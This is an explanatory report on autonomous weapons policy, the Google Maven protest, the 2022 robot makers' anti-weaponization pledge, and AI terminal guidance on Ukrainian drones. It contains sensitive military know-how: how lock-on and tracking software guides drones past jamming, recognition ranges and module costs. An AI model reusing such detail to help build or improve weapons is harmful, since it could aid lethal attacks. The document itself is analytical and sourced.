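# Autonomous weapons and the engineer's role: how AI and robotics technologists have responded to military demand since 2022

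## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what engineers had promised before 2022

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles, but cheap drones and better image-recognition software have made many more kinds possible. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, military demand for AI and robotics has grown sharply, and the people who build these technologies have had to decide whether to meet it, meet it on conditions, or refuse. Thousands of researchers had already signed letters and a pledge against autonomous weapons between 2015 and 2018, and in 2018 Google's staff pressured the company into leaving a project for the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War).

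### The definition in US policy

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon, and governments disagree about what the term should cover, so many writers use the definition in the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023): a weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. The original 2012 directive used the words "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to prohibit and regulate such weapons, noted that the 2023 revision dropped "human". But the meaning stayed the same, because the new text defines an operator as a person.

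The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of whether they use AI. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if it attacks only the individual targets or the specific group of targets that an operator has selected. It may still search for candidates, track them, point them out to the operator, time the shot and home in at the end. This homing is called terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the weapon through the last stretch to a target, usually one a person has already chosen.

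The Pentagon counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific group, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone that a crew sends after one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same drone is autonomous if it is sent to attack any tank of a given model that it comes across. Homing missiles that lock on only after launch are a borderline case. The Pentagon counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

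The directive allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve a new one before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that it keeps its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, chiefly those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against a rush of incoming fire while an operator watches and can step in. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, is the usual example.

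The Pentagon's policy requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement while planning a mission, well before the weapon meets a target. The policy does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each attack before it happens, though Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often say it does. Horowitz (2025), who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy as the 2023 revision began, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no such requirement exists. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had made the same point about the 2012 text in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

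President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued in June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The 2023 text was therefore still in force when AI companies and the Pentagon clashed over contracts earlier in 2026.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence of actions that ends in an attack a "kill chain". CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, uses the term for everything from detection to engagement. The chain can be divided into six steps: find, identify, choose, approve, steer and strike.

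An FPV drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies using live video from its camera. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people for one strike with an FPV drone carrying explosives. The team includes a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software can take over much of this work, one step at a time.

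| Step | What people do | What software can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Watch video from a reconnaissance drone | Scan the footage and flag objects |
| Identify | Judge whether a shape is a tank, a tractor or a decoy | Label the object (target recognition) |
| Choose | Pick one target among those in view | Rank the candidates, or lock on to one |
| Approve | Give the order to attack | Nothing, while a human is in the loop; otherwise the order to launch has to cover whatever the drone attacks |
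| Steer | Fly the drone by its video feed | Fly the route, then home in (terminal guidance) |
| Strike | Fly into the target or trigger the charge | Trigger the charge on arrival |

A unit can buy one of the functions in this table without the others. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian firms selling such functions as separate modules that fit many different drones. Each module is a compact chip with its software and sometimes a camera. CSIS found that in Ukraine, recognition, tracking and navigation were becoming automatic, while people still made the decision to attack.

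Suppose a unit fits a drone with only terminal guidance. The pilot picks out a truck on the screen and locks the software on to it, and the drone finishes the flight even if jamming (radio interference) cuts it off from the pilot. Nobody can call the drone back once the link is lost, but it is still semi-autonomous because a person chose the truck. If the unit adds target recognition, the screen also marks trucks the pilot might have missed, but a person still chooses the target. If the unit then changes the software to lock on to the first truck it recognises, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, even though the airframe, camera and chip may be exactly the same.

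For an engineer, autonomy comes in degrees, even though the policy draws a single line. Which side of that line a weapon falls on can also depend on the rules for its use rather than its design. According to a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. Specialists are also inconsistent about which degree of autonomy they mean. Bondar and Mande write in one passage that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

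### Where an engineer's work comes in

Some engineers build the weapon itself: the drone, its warhead, or the module that guides it to the target. They know what the weapon is for, and Directive 3000.09 governs it in the United States.

Others write targeting software, which runs on the ground, combines intelligence, and proposes or ranks targets for commanders. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made a formal long-term programme in March 2026. Directive 3000.09 exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only proposes targets to a person arguably escapes its reviews. Yet a commander who approves a target that software has found, labelled and ranked may know little about the target beyond what the software supplied. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to close this gap by defining autonomous weapons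 to include any software that can select targets and direct force without a person. The *Just Security* article also favours tighter definitions, but argues that a wholesale rewrite is unnecessary.

Many more engineers make general-purpose technology that can also have military uses, such as language models, cloud computing and walking robots. They may never have thought of their work as making weapons. Eaves (2018) wrote in *Tech workers revolt* that someone who joined Raytheon knew they would build war machines, but that big data, cloud computing and AI have made it much less clear what a weapon is and who makes one. The path from such a product to an attack is usually indirect. A Google DeepMind researcher pointed out in 2026 that current language models are too large and too slow to run on a drone. They can, however, run in a data centre and help find, identify and choose targets.

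### The open letters and the pledge, 2015 to 2018

AI researchers first organised against autonomous weapons themselves. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, released an open letter at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its signers included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and thousands of AI and robotics researchers. The letter's definition of autonomous weapons was close to the Pentagon's. It covered armed quadcopters that hunt for people who match a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones if humans made all the targeting decisions.

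The signers warned of an arms race. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not need rare materials, so once one major power built them they would become cheap and common, and would reach dictators, warlords and terrorists. The signers accepted that replacing soldiers with machines would spare the owner's troops, but argued that it would also make going to war easier. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They did not ask researchers to avoid all military work, and they wrote that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians in other ways.

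In August 2017 the founders and heads of 116 robotics and AI companies, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the United Nations body that negotiates limits on conventional weapons, urging its member states to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. The appeal carried some weight because the signers' companies might have sold the technology. Like the 2015 letter, however, it left the duty to act with governments and did not commit the signers to anything.

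The pledge of July 2018 did bind its signers, at least morally. The Future of Life Institute again organised it, and more than 2,000 individuals and over 150 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge had no means of enforcement, and it still allowed a good deal of military work. A signer could build terminal guidance for a target that a person had chosen, or software that sorts drone footage, without breaking it.

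### Project Maven

The best-known revolt among engineers was over software for sorting drone footage. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied machine-learning software that picked out objects such as vehicles and people in the footage and flagged them for an analyst. Google described the work as non-offensive and said a human reviewed the results. Of the steps above, the software helped with finding and identifying but not with choosing, approving or striking, so it was not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

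Many of Google's staff thought the distinction irrelevant, because the purpose of identifying objects was to help the military find targets. Eaves reported that by April 2018 more than 3,000 of them had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to cancel its work on Maven and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Several employees resigned. Less than two months after the letter became public, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

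In June 2018 Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, for other technology whose main purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The staff had asked for much more. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

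The principles had at least some effect that autumn. Google pulled out of the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked the security clearances the contract required, according to *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, an October 2018 opinion piece in Scientific American that sided with the protesters. Google may therefore have given up little by withdrawing. It dropped the explicit weapons pledge in February 2025. Other contractors, above all the data-analysis company Palantir, took over Google's work on Maven, which grew into the Maven Smart System.

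### The reasons given in 2018

The Google letter rested on the moral claim that "Google should not be in the business of war". Tech workers also made arguments specific to general-purpose technology. One was that employees had not consented to military work. Microsoft employees protesting against their company's bid for JEDI wrote that they had joined to help people achieve more, not to end lives. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, made a similar point years later, telling Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that people who had not expected to work for a defence contractor suddenly did. The Tech Workers Coalition, a group of industry employees, objected on behalf of customers, arguing in a petition that companies holding sensitive data from users all over the world should not build offensive technology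 for one country's military.

The protesters also faced the replaceability argument, that refusing makes little difference because someone else will do the work. The Microsoft employees replied that workers at the next company should refuse as well, and added that "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position." This is a coherent answer about duty, but refusing would make much difference only if it spread, and Maven's survival is evidence against that. More than 100 engineering students at Stanford and elsewhere tried to spread it by vowing to take no part in developing technologies of war and to avoid employers that would not rule out military uses of their products.

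Executives made most of the case for taking part. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in October 2018 that the United States would be in trouble if its big technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, and that a company that withdrew would lose its say in how armed forces use AI. He offered to let employees who objected move to other projects. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had already argued for about a decade that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than people do. He reasoned that a robot feels neither fear nor anger and need not protect itself, so it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot.

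Both sides were arguing mainly about American power. The *Scientific American* article supported the refusers by listing the deaths from US wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, while the executives spoke of defending the United States, which was not being invaded. The staff also had leverage that their successors in 2026 would largely lack. The companies could not easily replace them and, in Eaves's judgement, the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley at least as much as Silicon Valley needed it.

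## The robot makers' pledge of October 2022 and what became of it

In October 2022, eight months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, six robotics organisations promised not to arm their products or help anyone else to do so. The signatories included Boston Dynamics, an American company owned by the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, and Unitree Robotics, of Hangzhou in China, which sells four-legged robots for far less. The others were ANYbotics, which makes walking inspection robots; Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid for warehouses; Clearpath Robotics, which makes wheeled robots, many of them for researchers; and Open Robotics, which maintained ROS, free software that many robots run on. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a Unitree robot that carried an assault rifle.

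### What the signers promised

The news site Axios first reported the letter in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), and Business Wire distributed it as *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022). Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios he was concerned about "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm robots that anyone could buy. In 2021 an art collective had already mounted a paintball gun on a Spot, and a video released in July 2022 showed a Unitree robot firing a weapon, according to Military Times' *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized. Will anyone listen?* (2022). The signers argued that arming robots that can go where people live and work would create new dangers and make the public lose trust in the industry. They did not mention Ukraine or any other war.

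Their central promise was not to weaponize "our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. The promise covered remotely controlled robots as well as autonomous ones, so it went further in that respect than the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which would have let a signer build armed robots operated by remote control. But it applied only to the signers' own general-purpose products. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which welcomed the letter in *Robotics industry takes a stand*, pointed out that the companies could still work with armies or police on other kinds of robots.

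The signers also promised to review how customers intended to use the robots "when possible", a qualifier that does not apply to the central promise. It is realistic, since a company cannot question someone who buys from a dealer. But the signers set no minimum number of reviews, so a company that checked very few orders could still claim to have kept its word. They also promised to "explore" technical features that would reduce the risk, which does not oblige them to build any.

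Finally, the signers wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. This meant that they were not criticising the missiles, drones and other weapons that armed forces already had. It did not permit governments to arm the signers' robots, because the central promise has no exception for governments. Under the pledge, for example, Boston Dynamics would not help Ukraine arm a Spot, though it had no stated objection to Ukraine's drones.

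### What a maker can enforce after a sale

A maker has the most control before it sells a robot, when it can still turn the customer away. After the sale, it relies mainly on its contract. Under the December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, a buyer who uses Spot as a weapon, or to enable any weapon, loses the warranty, and the software licence ends immediately. The company may also disable some or all of the robot's functions, and the contract's usual cap on damages does not apply. Before their first robot arrives, American police forces and other public safety customers must publish a policy on how they will use Spot.

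Leasing gives Boston Dynamics more control. Under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease*, the company still owns the robot and may inspect it on ten days' notice. If it receives credible information that a customer is violating the terms, it can cancel the lease and repossess the robot.

All of this depends on the maker finding out, and once a robot has passed through one or two dealers, the maker may not know who has it. A remote lockout also works only if the shutdown command, or the refusal to renew a licence, reaches the robot, and a user may be able to prevent that by keeping it offline. The sale terms send disputes to courts in Massachusetts, which have little power over a foreign army.

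Free software is harder still to control. Open Robotics (2022) admitted in its post about the letter that its permissive licences made it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep ROS out of weapons. Makers of open-source flight software have the same problem. Open Robotics could still withhold its staff's expertise and labour, and it promised to do so.

The drone maker DJI, which did not sign the pledge, failed to keep its products out of the war in Ukraine by refusing to sell them. In April 2022 the Chinese company, the world's largest maker of small camera drones, suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine. It said it was "unequivocally opposed" to attaching weapons to its products, Packet Storm reported. The suspension made the drones less convenient to buy, for Ukraine as well as for the country invading it. Both armies went on using DJI quadcopters to watch the front and drop grenades,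 because volunteers and traders bought them in other countries. Russian programmers also circulated altered firmware that removed DJI's flight restrictions.

### Unitree's robots in military hands

In August 2022, before Unitree signed the letter, Russian media showed what appeared to be its Go1 robot with a rocket launcher on its back. Chen Li, a co-founder, told the South China Morning Post that Unitree knew of no such use and that the robot was for civilians only. The company said it could not trace the robot and blamed resellers.

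After the pledge, armed forces used Unitree's robots more openly. US Marines fired an anti-tank rocket launcher from a Go1 at a base in California in September 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Unitree Robotics*. In May 2024, China's army took two robot dogs, weighing about 15 and 50 kilograms, to an exercise in Cambodia, Janes reported. Television footage showed a rifle-carrying robot with Unitree's name clearly visible, and a Chinese soldier said such a machine could replace people in urban combat to "identify enemy and strike the target", according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*. Unitree replied that it did not sell to China's military. The NZ Herald noted that outsiders did not know how the army had obtained the robot.

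More cases followed. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, described a Chinese military video in which a rifle-carrying robot bearing the Unitree Go2 logo fires at a target. ThreatBeat's *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies Into Military Suppliers* reports that Unitree machines with rifles and rocket launchers featured in a training exercise at a vocational college in Chongqing in July 2025. In August 2025 Unitree answered that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of Unitree's wheeled-legged AS2-W appeared in joint drills in Mongolia in the summer of 2026.

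Unitree's robots seem to have reached other armed forces too. Janes (2026) identified at least five four-legged robots supporting Emirati and Azerbaijani soldiers clearing buildings near Abu Dhabi, and found that the robots looked identical to Unitree's B2. But DW found that a widely shared video of armed humanoids based on the company's G1 was AI-generated.

If Unitree's account is true, the company may have kept the letter of its pledge. It promised not to weaponize its robots or support others who did, and a dealer's customer can mount a rifle on one without the company's help. But by 2024 Unitree had known for almost two years that its robots could reach armies through resellers. If it took the pledge seriously, it had reason to tighten its sales or find a way to trace its robots. Kharon has also questioned how separate Unitree is from China's defence industry. In a later investigation,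 it found links between Unitree's partner network and an armed "robot wolf" built for the Chinese army, though these links do not prove that Unitree itself worked on a weapon.

The Pentagon briefly listed Unitree as an alleged Chinese military company in 2026, and in July of that year US regulators barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots (AP, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, 2026). Yet a former US defence technology official and three leading researchers told Martina that Unitree based its most successful designs on advances in four-legged movement that the US Army Research Laboratory and other US military programmes had paid for (*How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, 2026). An engineer who works on how a robot walks therefore has even less control over its eventual use than a company that sells the finished machine.

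### Boston Dynamics and the other signers

The clearest case of the pledge affecting a sale came in 2026. Boston Dynamics had agreed to sell its Spot robot to a firm that equips police departments, and the plan was to fit it with "flash bang" grenades, which stun people with light and noise. An internal ethics committee approved the deal after considering that it could make some situations safer for officers. Staff objected at a companywide meeting, and the company soon withdrew from the deal, according to Semafor's May article *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal*.

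A Boston Dynamics spokesperson said the terms of that sale barred protest control and limited the robot to incidents involving armed or barricaded suspects or hostages. But former employees feared that police would use it against protesters anyway and that the company could not stop them. The spokesperson said the company withdrew because the deal risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge". The ethics committee had approved the sale despite the pledge, but objectors could hold the company to that public promise, and executives could cite it as a reason to back down.

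Boston Dynamics still sells unarmed robots to governments. In September 2026, NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) reported that the US immigration enforcement agency wanted Spot, and the company repeated that any attempt to weaponize it was "strictly prohibited". *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) reported that the agency has a contract to use the robots in hazardous places such as border tunnels. The pledge allows this, a gap that critics noticed from the start. James Vincent of The Verge, quoted by Stop Killer Robots, wrote that the letter left room for robots to do surveillance and reconnaissance alongside soldiers or police, and Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop* called the company's principles "up for interpretation".

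Boston Dynamics has also changed the wording of its ethical principles. In October 2022, as quoted by Jacob Seitz of the Daily Dot, the principles ruled out selling to or partnering with anyone who wanted to use the company's robots as weapons. In the later text, the company promises not to "authorize nor partner with" such people. "Authorize" may cover more of what happens after a sale, but the later text no longer explicitly rules out selling to them.

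Commercial pressure on Boston Dynamics is growing. Playter stepped down in February 2026, and Hyundai's shares rose 5.9% as investors expected it to commercialise the robots faster, according to Reuters' *CEO of Boston Dynamics to step down* (2026). Hyundai never signed the letter. Stop Killer Robots noted in 2022 that Hyundai Rotem, a sister company of Boston Dynamics, was developing a walking robot with unmanned weapon systems and had described another of its military robots as based on Spot.

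Two other signers were also acquired, in whole or in part. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought the commercial arm of Open Robotics in December 2022, and the industrial group Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023. The letter has no clause binding new owners. ANYbotics still had the full text on its website in July 2026.

### The companies that want military customers

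Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia did not sign the letter. It sells four-legged robots to armed forces, and one of them had already appeared in public with a rifle on its back when the letter came out. An army can therefore get an armed robot dog without deceiving Boston Dynamics.

Humanoid makers have divided in a similar way. Boston Dynamics and Agility make humanoids, which count as general-purpose robots under the pledge. Figure, a Californian company that did not sign, went further than the pledge by ruling out all military and defence work in its founding plan. Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, has signed a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers, according to *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026). Eric Trump, the president's son, has invested in the company and advises it, the German broadcaster ntv reported in *Eric Trumps humanoide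 Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026).

Foundation has tested its robot, Phantom, in Ukraine. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026) described the robots being tested as armed. But the Hungarian daily Népszava, in *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that Phantom had so far mostly carried supplies and might use weapons from 2027. Even supply work can come close to fighting. ntv illustrated its report with a Phantom loading a mortar, a job that Boston Dynamics' ban on enabling any weapon would presumably rule out.

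Ukraine wants such machines because so many soldiers die in infantry assaults. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told Livingstone (2026) that he wanted humanoid-like robots at the front within six months and an assault without infantry within a year (*Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*). Humanoids may not be the way to reach those goals. In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) judged that simpler wheeled robots still had the advantage because of short-term costs and the limits of the technology.

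### What the pledge changed

The letter did not change the internal rules of at least two signers. Open Robotics said the letter codified policies it had always followed, and Boston Dynamics noted in *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* that its terms of sale already prohibited use as a weapon. The letter made those rules public and easier for staff and journalists to invoke, which mattered in the flash bang case. There is no sign that it prevented any army from obtaining armed robots.

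The signers wrote in the letter that their commitment alone was not enough, and they asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse. Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* quoted their hope that their "strength in numbers" would move policymakers. By June 2024, Boston Dynamics had played a leading part in introducing bills on weaponized robots in three US states, according to IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics' Brendan Schulman on AI-enabled Robot Ethics* (2024). Such laws could deter the hobbyists and pranksters who had prompted the letter, but they could not restrain a foreign army.

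Boston Dynamics also defends selling unarmed robots to police and armed forces, arguing that they can inspect unexploded bombs and search damaged buildings in place of people. This is reasonable for a company that objects to arming its robots but not to armed forces themselves. But it requires the company to know what its customers are doing, which is much easier with a few large buyers of an expensive robot than with the many buyers of Unitree's $1,600 Go2.

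## How drones in Ukraine came to guide themselves, and what the evidence shows

Drones have played a much larger part in the war in Ukraine than walking robots. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, attributed roughly 70 to 80% of battlefield casualties to drones. Most drones have a pilot, and most pilots depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Engineers on both sides therefore began adding software that could finish an attack after the link failed. By mid-2026 both armies used this software on a large scale, and Russia was testing drones that, according to Ukrainian investigators, also selected their final targets.

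### Why jamming created the demand

An FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer broadcasts a stronger signal on the same frequencies and drowns out the video, the commands or both. According to CSIS, Russian forces use portable jammers to protect a valuable vehicle or position within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, which cuts the link just as the drone makes its final approach. They also use larger jammers to disrupt radio across much wider areas.

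The best figures from a single team come from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its sorties. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of them. About 3% failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least another 3% because a second drone used the same frequency.

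Pilots also lose the signal when a hill or building blocks it, which often happens as the drone descends towards a target. Jajcay says pilots usually work around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target, and hoping that momentum carries it there. This works badly against targets as small as a doorway. Terminal guidance lets the drone steer itself over that last stretch.

Crews had tried other remedies, such as switching rapidly between frequencies, but *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (Kirichenko, 2024) reported that jammers could use algorithms to predict the switches. It also cited Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, as saying that FPV hit rates had fallen steadily. Most units were hitting their targets 30 to 50% of the time, and inexperienced pilots as little as 10%.

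Onboard guidance is useful even without jamming, because signal delays leave a pilot steering towards where a moving target used to be. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, in which time a truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres.

### How terminal guidance works

A guidance module with a camera from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100, according to CSIS. Kirichenko cites a National Guard pilot whose team modified its drones for as little as $100 to $200 each, using software that volunteer engineers had trained.

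The pilot flies most of the way by hand, watching the camera image. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot first enters a PIN, so that Russian soldiers who capture the drone cannot use its targeting function. The screen shows how strong the radio signal is compared with the noise. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. CSIS judges that this mode alone significantly improves the chance of success, even though it does not need to recognise anything.

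Some systems also recognise targets. A neural network trained on many labelled pictures scans the video and marks objects that resemble those in the pictures. Software from ZIR System, another Ukrainian firm, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. These labels are based on appearance, so a minivan gets the same label whether it carries soldiers or a family.

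The distance at which the software can recognise an object depends heavily on how many pixels the object fills. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree view and produces an image 720 pixels wide. At 500 metres, the image covers a strip 1,000 metres wide, so a tank seven metres long fills only about five pixels. At 100 metres, it fills about 25. A narrower lens or a sharper sensor helps, but better cameras are expensive, and most of these drones fly only once.

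Next the pilot chooses a target and locks on to it. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the enlarged part of the picture and flipped one switch. A red square closed around the truck, and the onboard computer took over flying.

From then on, the software has to find the same truck in every new frame, which is easier than recognising it from scratch. At 30 frames a second, a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, the highest speed VGI-9 is said to follow, travels only about 75 centimetres between frames, so the software can search close to where the target last appeared. It can still lose the vehicle behind smoke or confuse it with something similar nearby. The Fourth Law's module uses a separate neural network to redraw the target's outline as it moves.

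A second algorithm turns the target's position in the picture into steering commands. If the truck drifts to the left of the frame, the drone turns left, and it corrects for wind in the same way. None of this requires a radio link. CSIS found that drones in combat could recognise targets from about one kilometre away on average. A pilot who locks on at that distance has done so well before the drone comes within range of a 300-metre jammer. While the link lasts, a VGI-9 pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak spot in a tank's armour. Without those adjustments, the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where it would do most damage.

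People still launch the drone, fly it to the area, choose the target and lock on. The software then flies the part that demands the most skill. Jajcay says the standard course for Ukrainian drone pilots lasts about five weeks and that becoming highly proficient can take months, whereas CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. For an army short of soldiers, the shorter training may matter almost as much as resistance to jamming.

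### Fibre-optic cable as an alternative

A drone can also avoid jamming by unrolling a thin fibre-optic cable behind it. The pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact, without any AI. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes how both armies turned to fibre-optic drones while image-based guidance was still immature. Russia gained an advantage with them from mid-2024, largely because the drones were simple enough to make in large numbers.

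According to Jajcay, the cable can snag on obstacles, and the drone cannot circle or double back without tangling it. Several pilots he spoke to resisted using such drones. A drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled drone of similar range. But cable drones can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle to pass.

The cable is clearly better for human control. A pilot who sees a civilian step into view can turn away at the last moment, while a drone that has lost its radio link will carry on towards the target. Jamming alone therefore did not force armies to hand over the final approach to software. But drones that fly themselves have other advantages. One operator could direct strikes on several targets at once, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*).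 Operators could also work from farther back, which matters because Russian units hunt them.

### The CSIS figures

Kateryna Bondar's study for CSIS, published in early 2025, is the main source for the claim that terminal guidance greatly improves results. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. According to the study, the guidance software raises the hit rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and crews can often achieve with one or two drones what used to take eight or nine.

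These two findings are consistent. Suppose every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, independently of the others, and let *N* be the average number a crew uses to get one hit. The crew always uses the first drone. If it misses, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, the crew needs another *N* drones on average. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. A hit rate of 10% means ten drones per hit on average, 20% means five, 70% about 1.4 and 80% 1.25. Eight or nine drones per target corresponds to a hit rate of 11 to 12.5%, near the bottom of the range CSIS gives for drones without guidance.

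These are averages, and a commander also has to plan for bad luck. At a hit rate of 10%, ten drones will all miss about 35% of the time. At 75%, two drones will both miss about 6% of the time.

Less skilled crews gain proportionally more from guidance. CSIS states that guidance makes success three to four times more likely, which fits a starting rate of about 20%. The success rate would rise seven- or eightfold for a crew starting at 10%, but would at most double for one starting at 40%, a realistic figure for a good pilot.

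| Drones and crews | Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most FPV missions, flown by hand | 10–15% | 7–10 | CSIS |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | CSIS |
| Most Ukrainian units in late 2024 | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | Kirichenko |
| Jajcay's team, counting only sorties it flew | 43% | 2.3 | Jajcay |
| Drones with terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 | CSIS |
| FPV drones with AI, as a projection | About 80% | 1.25 | Kirichenko |

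Interviews cannot establish how much of the difference the software caused, and some of the people CSIS interviewed sell it. They may also have defined a hit differently. A manufacturer might start counting when the pilot locks on, while Jajcay counted from take-off and required the charge to explode. Guided drones were also scarce, so they may have gone to better crews, who may have saved them for clear days and easy targets. A firmer answer would require giving guided and ordinary drones to the same crews at random and recording every launch.

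AI-enhanced drones were scarce in 2024. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 of them that year, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that the country built. Some teams, like the National Guard pilot's, were also fitting modules themselves, so the real number was probably higher. Even so, the 70 to 80% hit rate applied to a small part of Ukraine's drone force.

Terminal guidance may be worth buying even if CSIS's figures are much too high. Jajcay puts the cost of one FPV sortie at about $500. A $100 module adds a fifth to that, so it lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, for example from 43% to 52%. A $200 module would have to raise the hit rate to about 60%.

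### The sceptics in 2025

The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither army had yet used AI drones at scale. Its evidence included the Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone whose automatic lock-on malfunctioned in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

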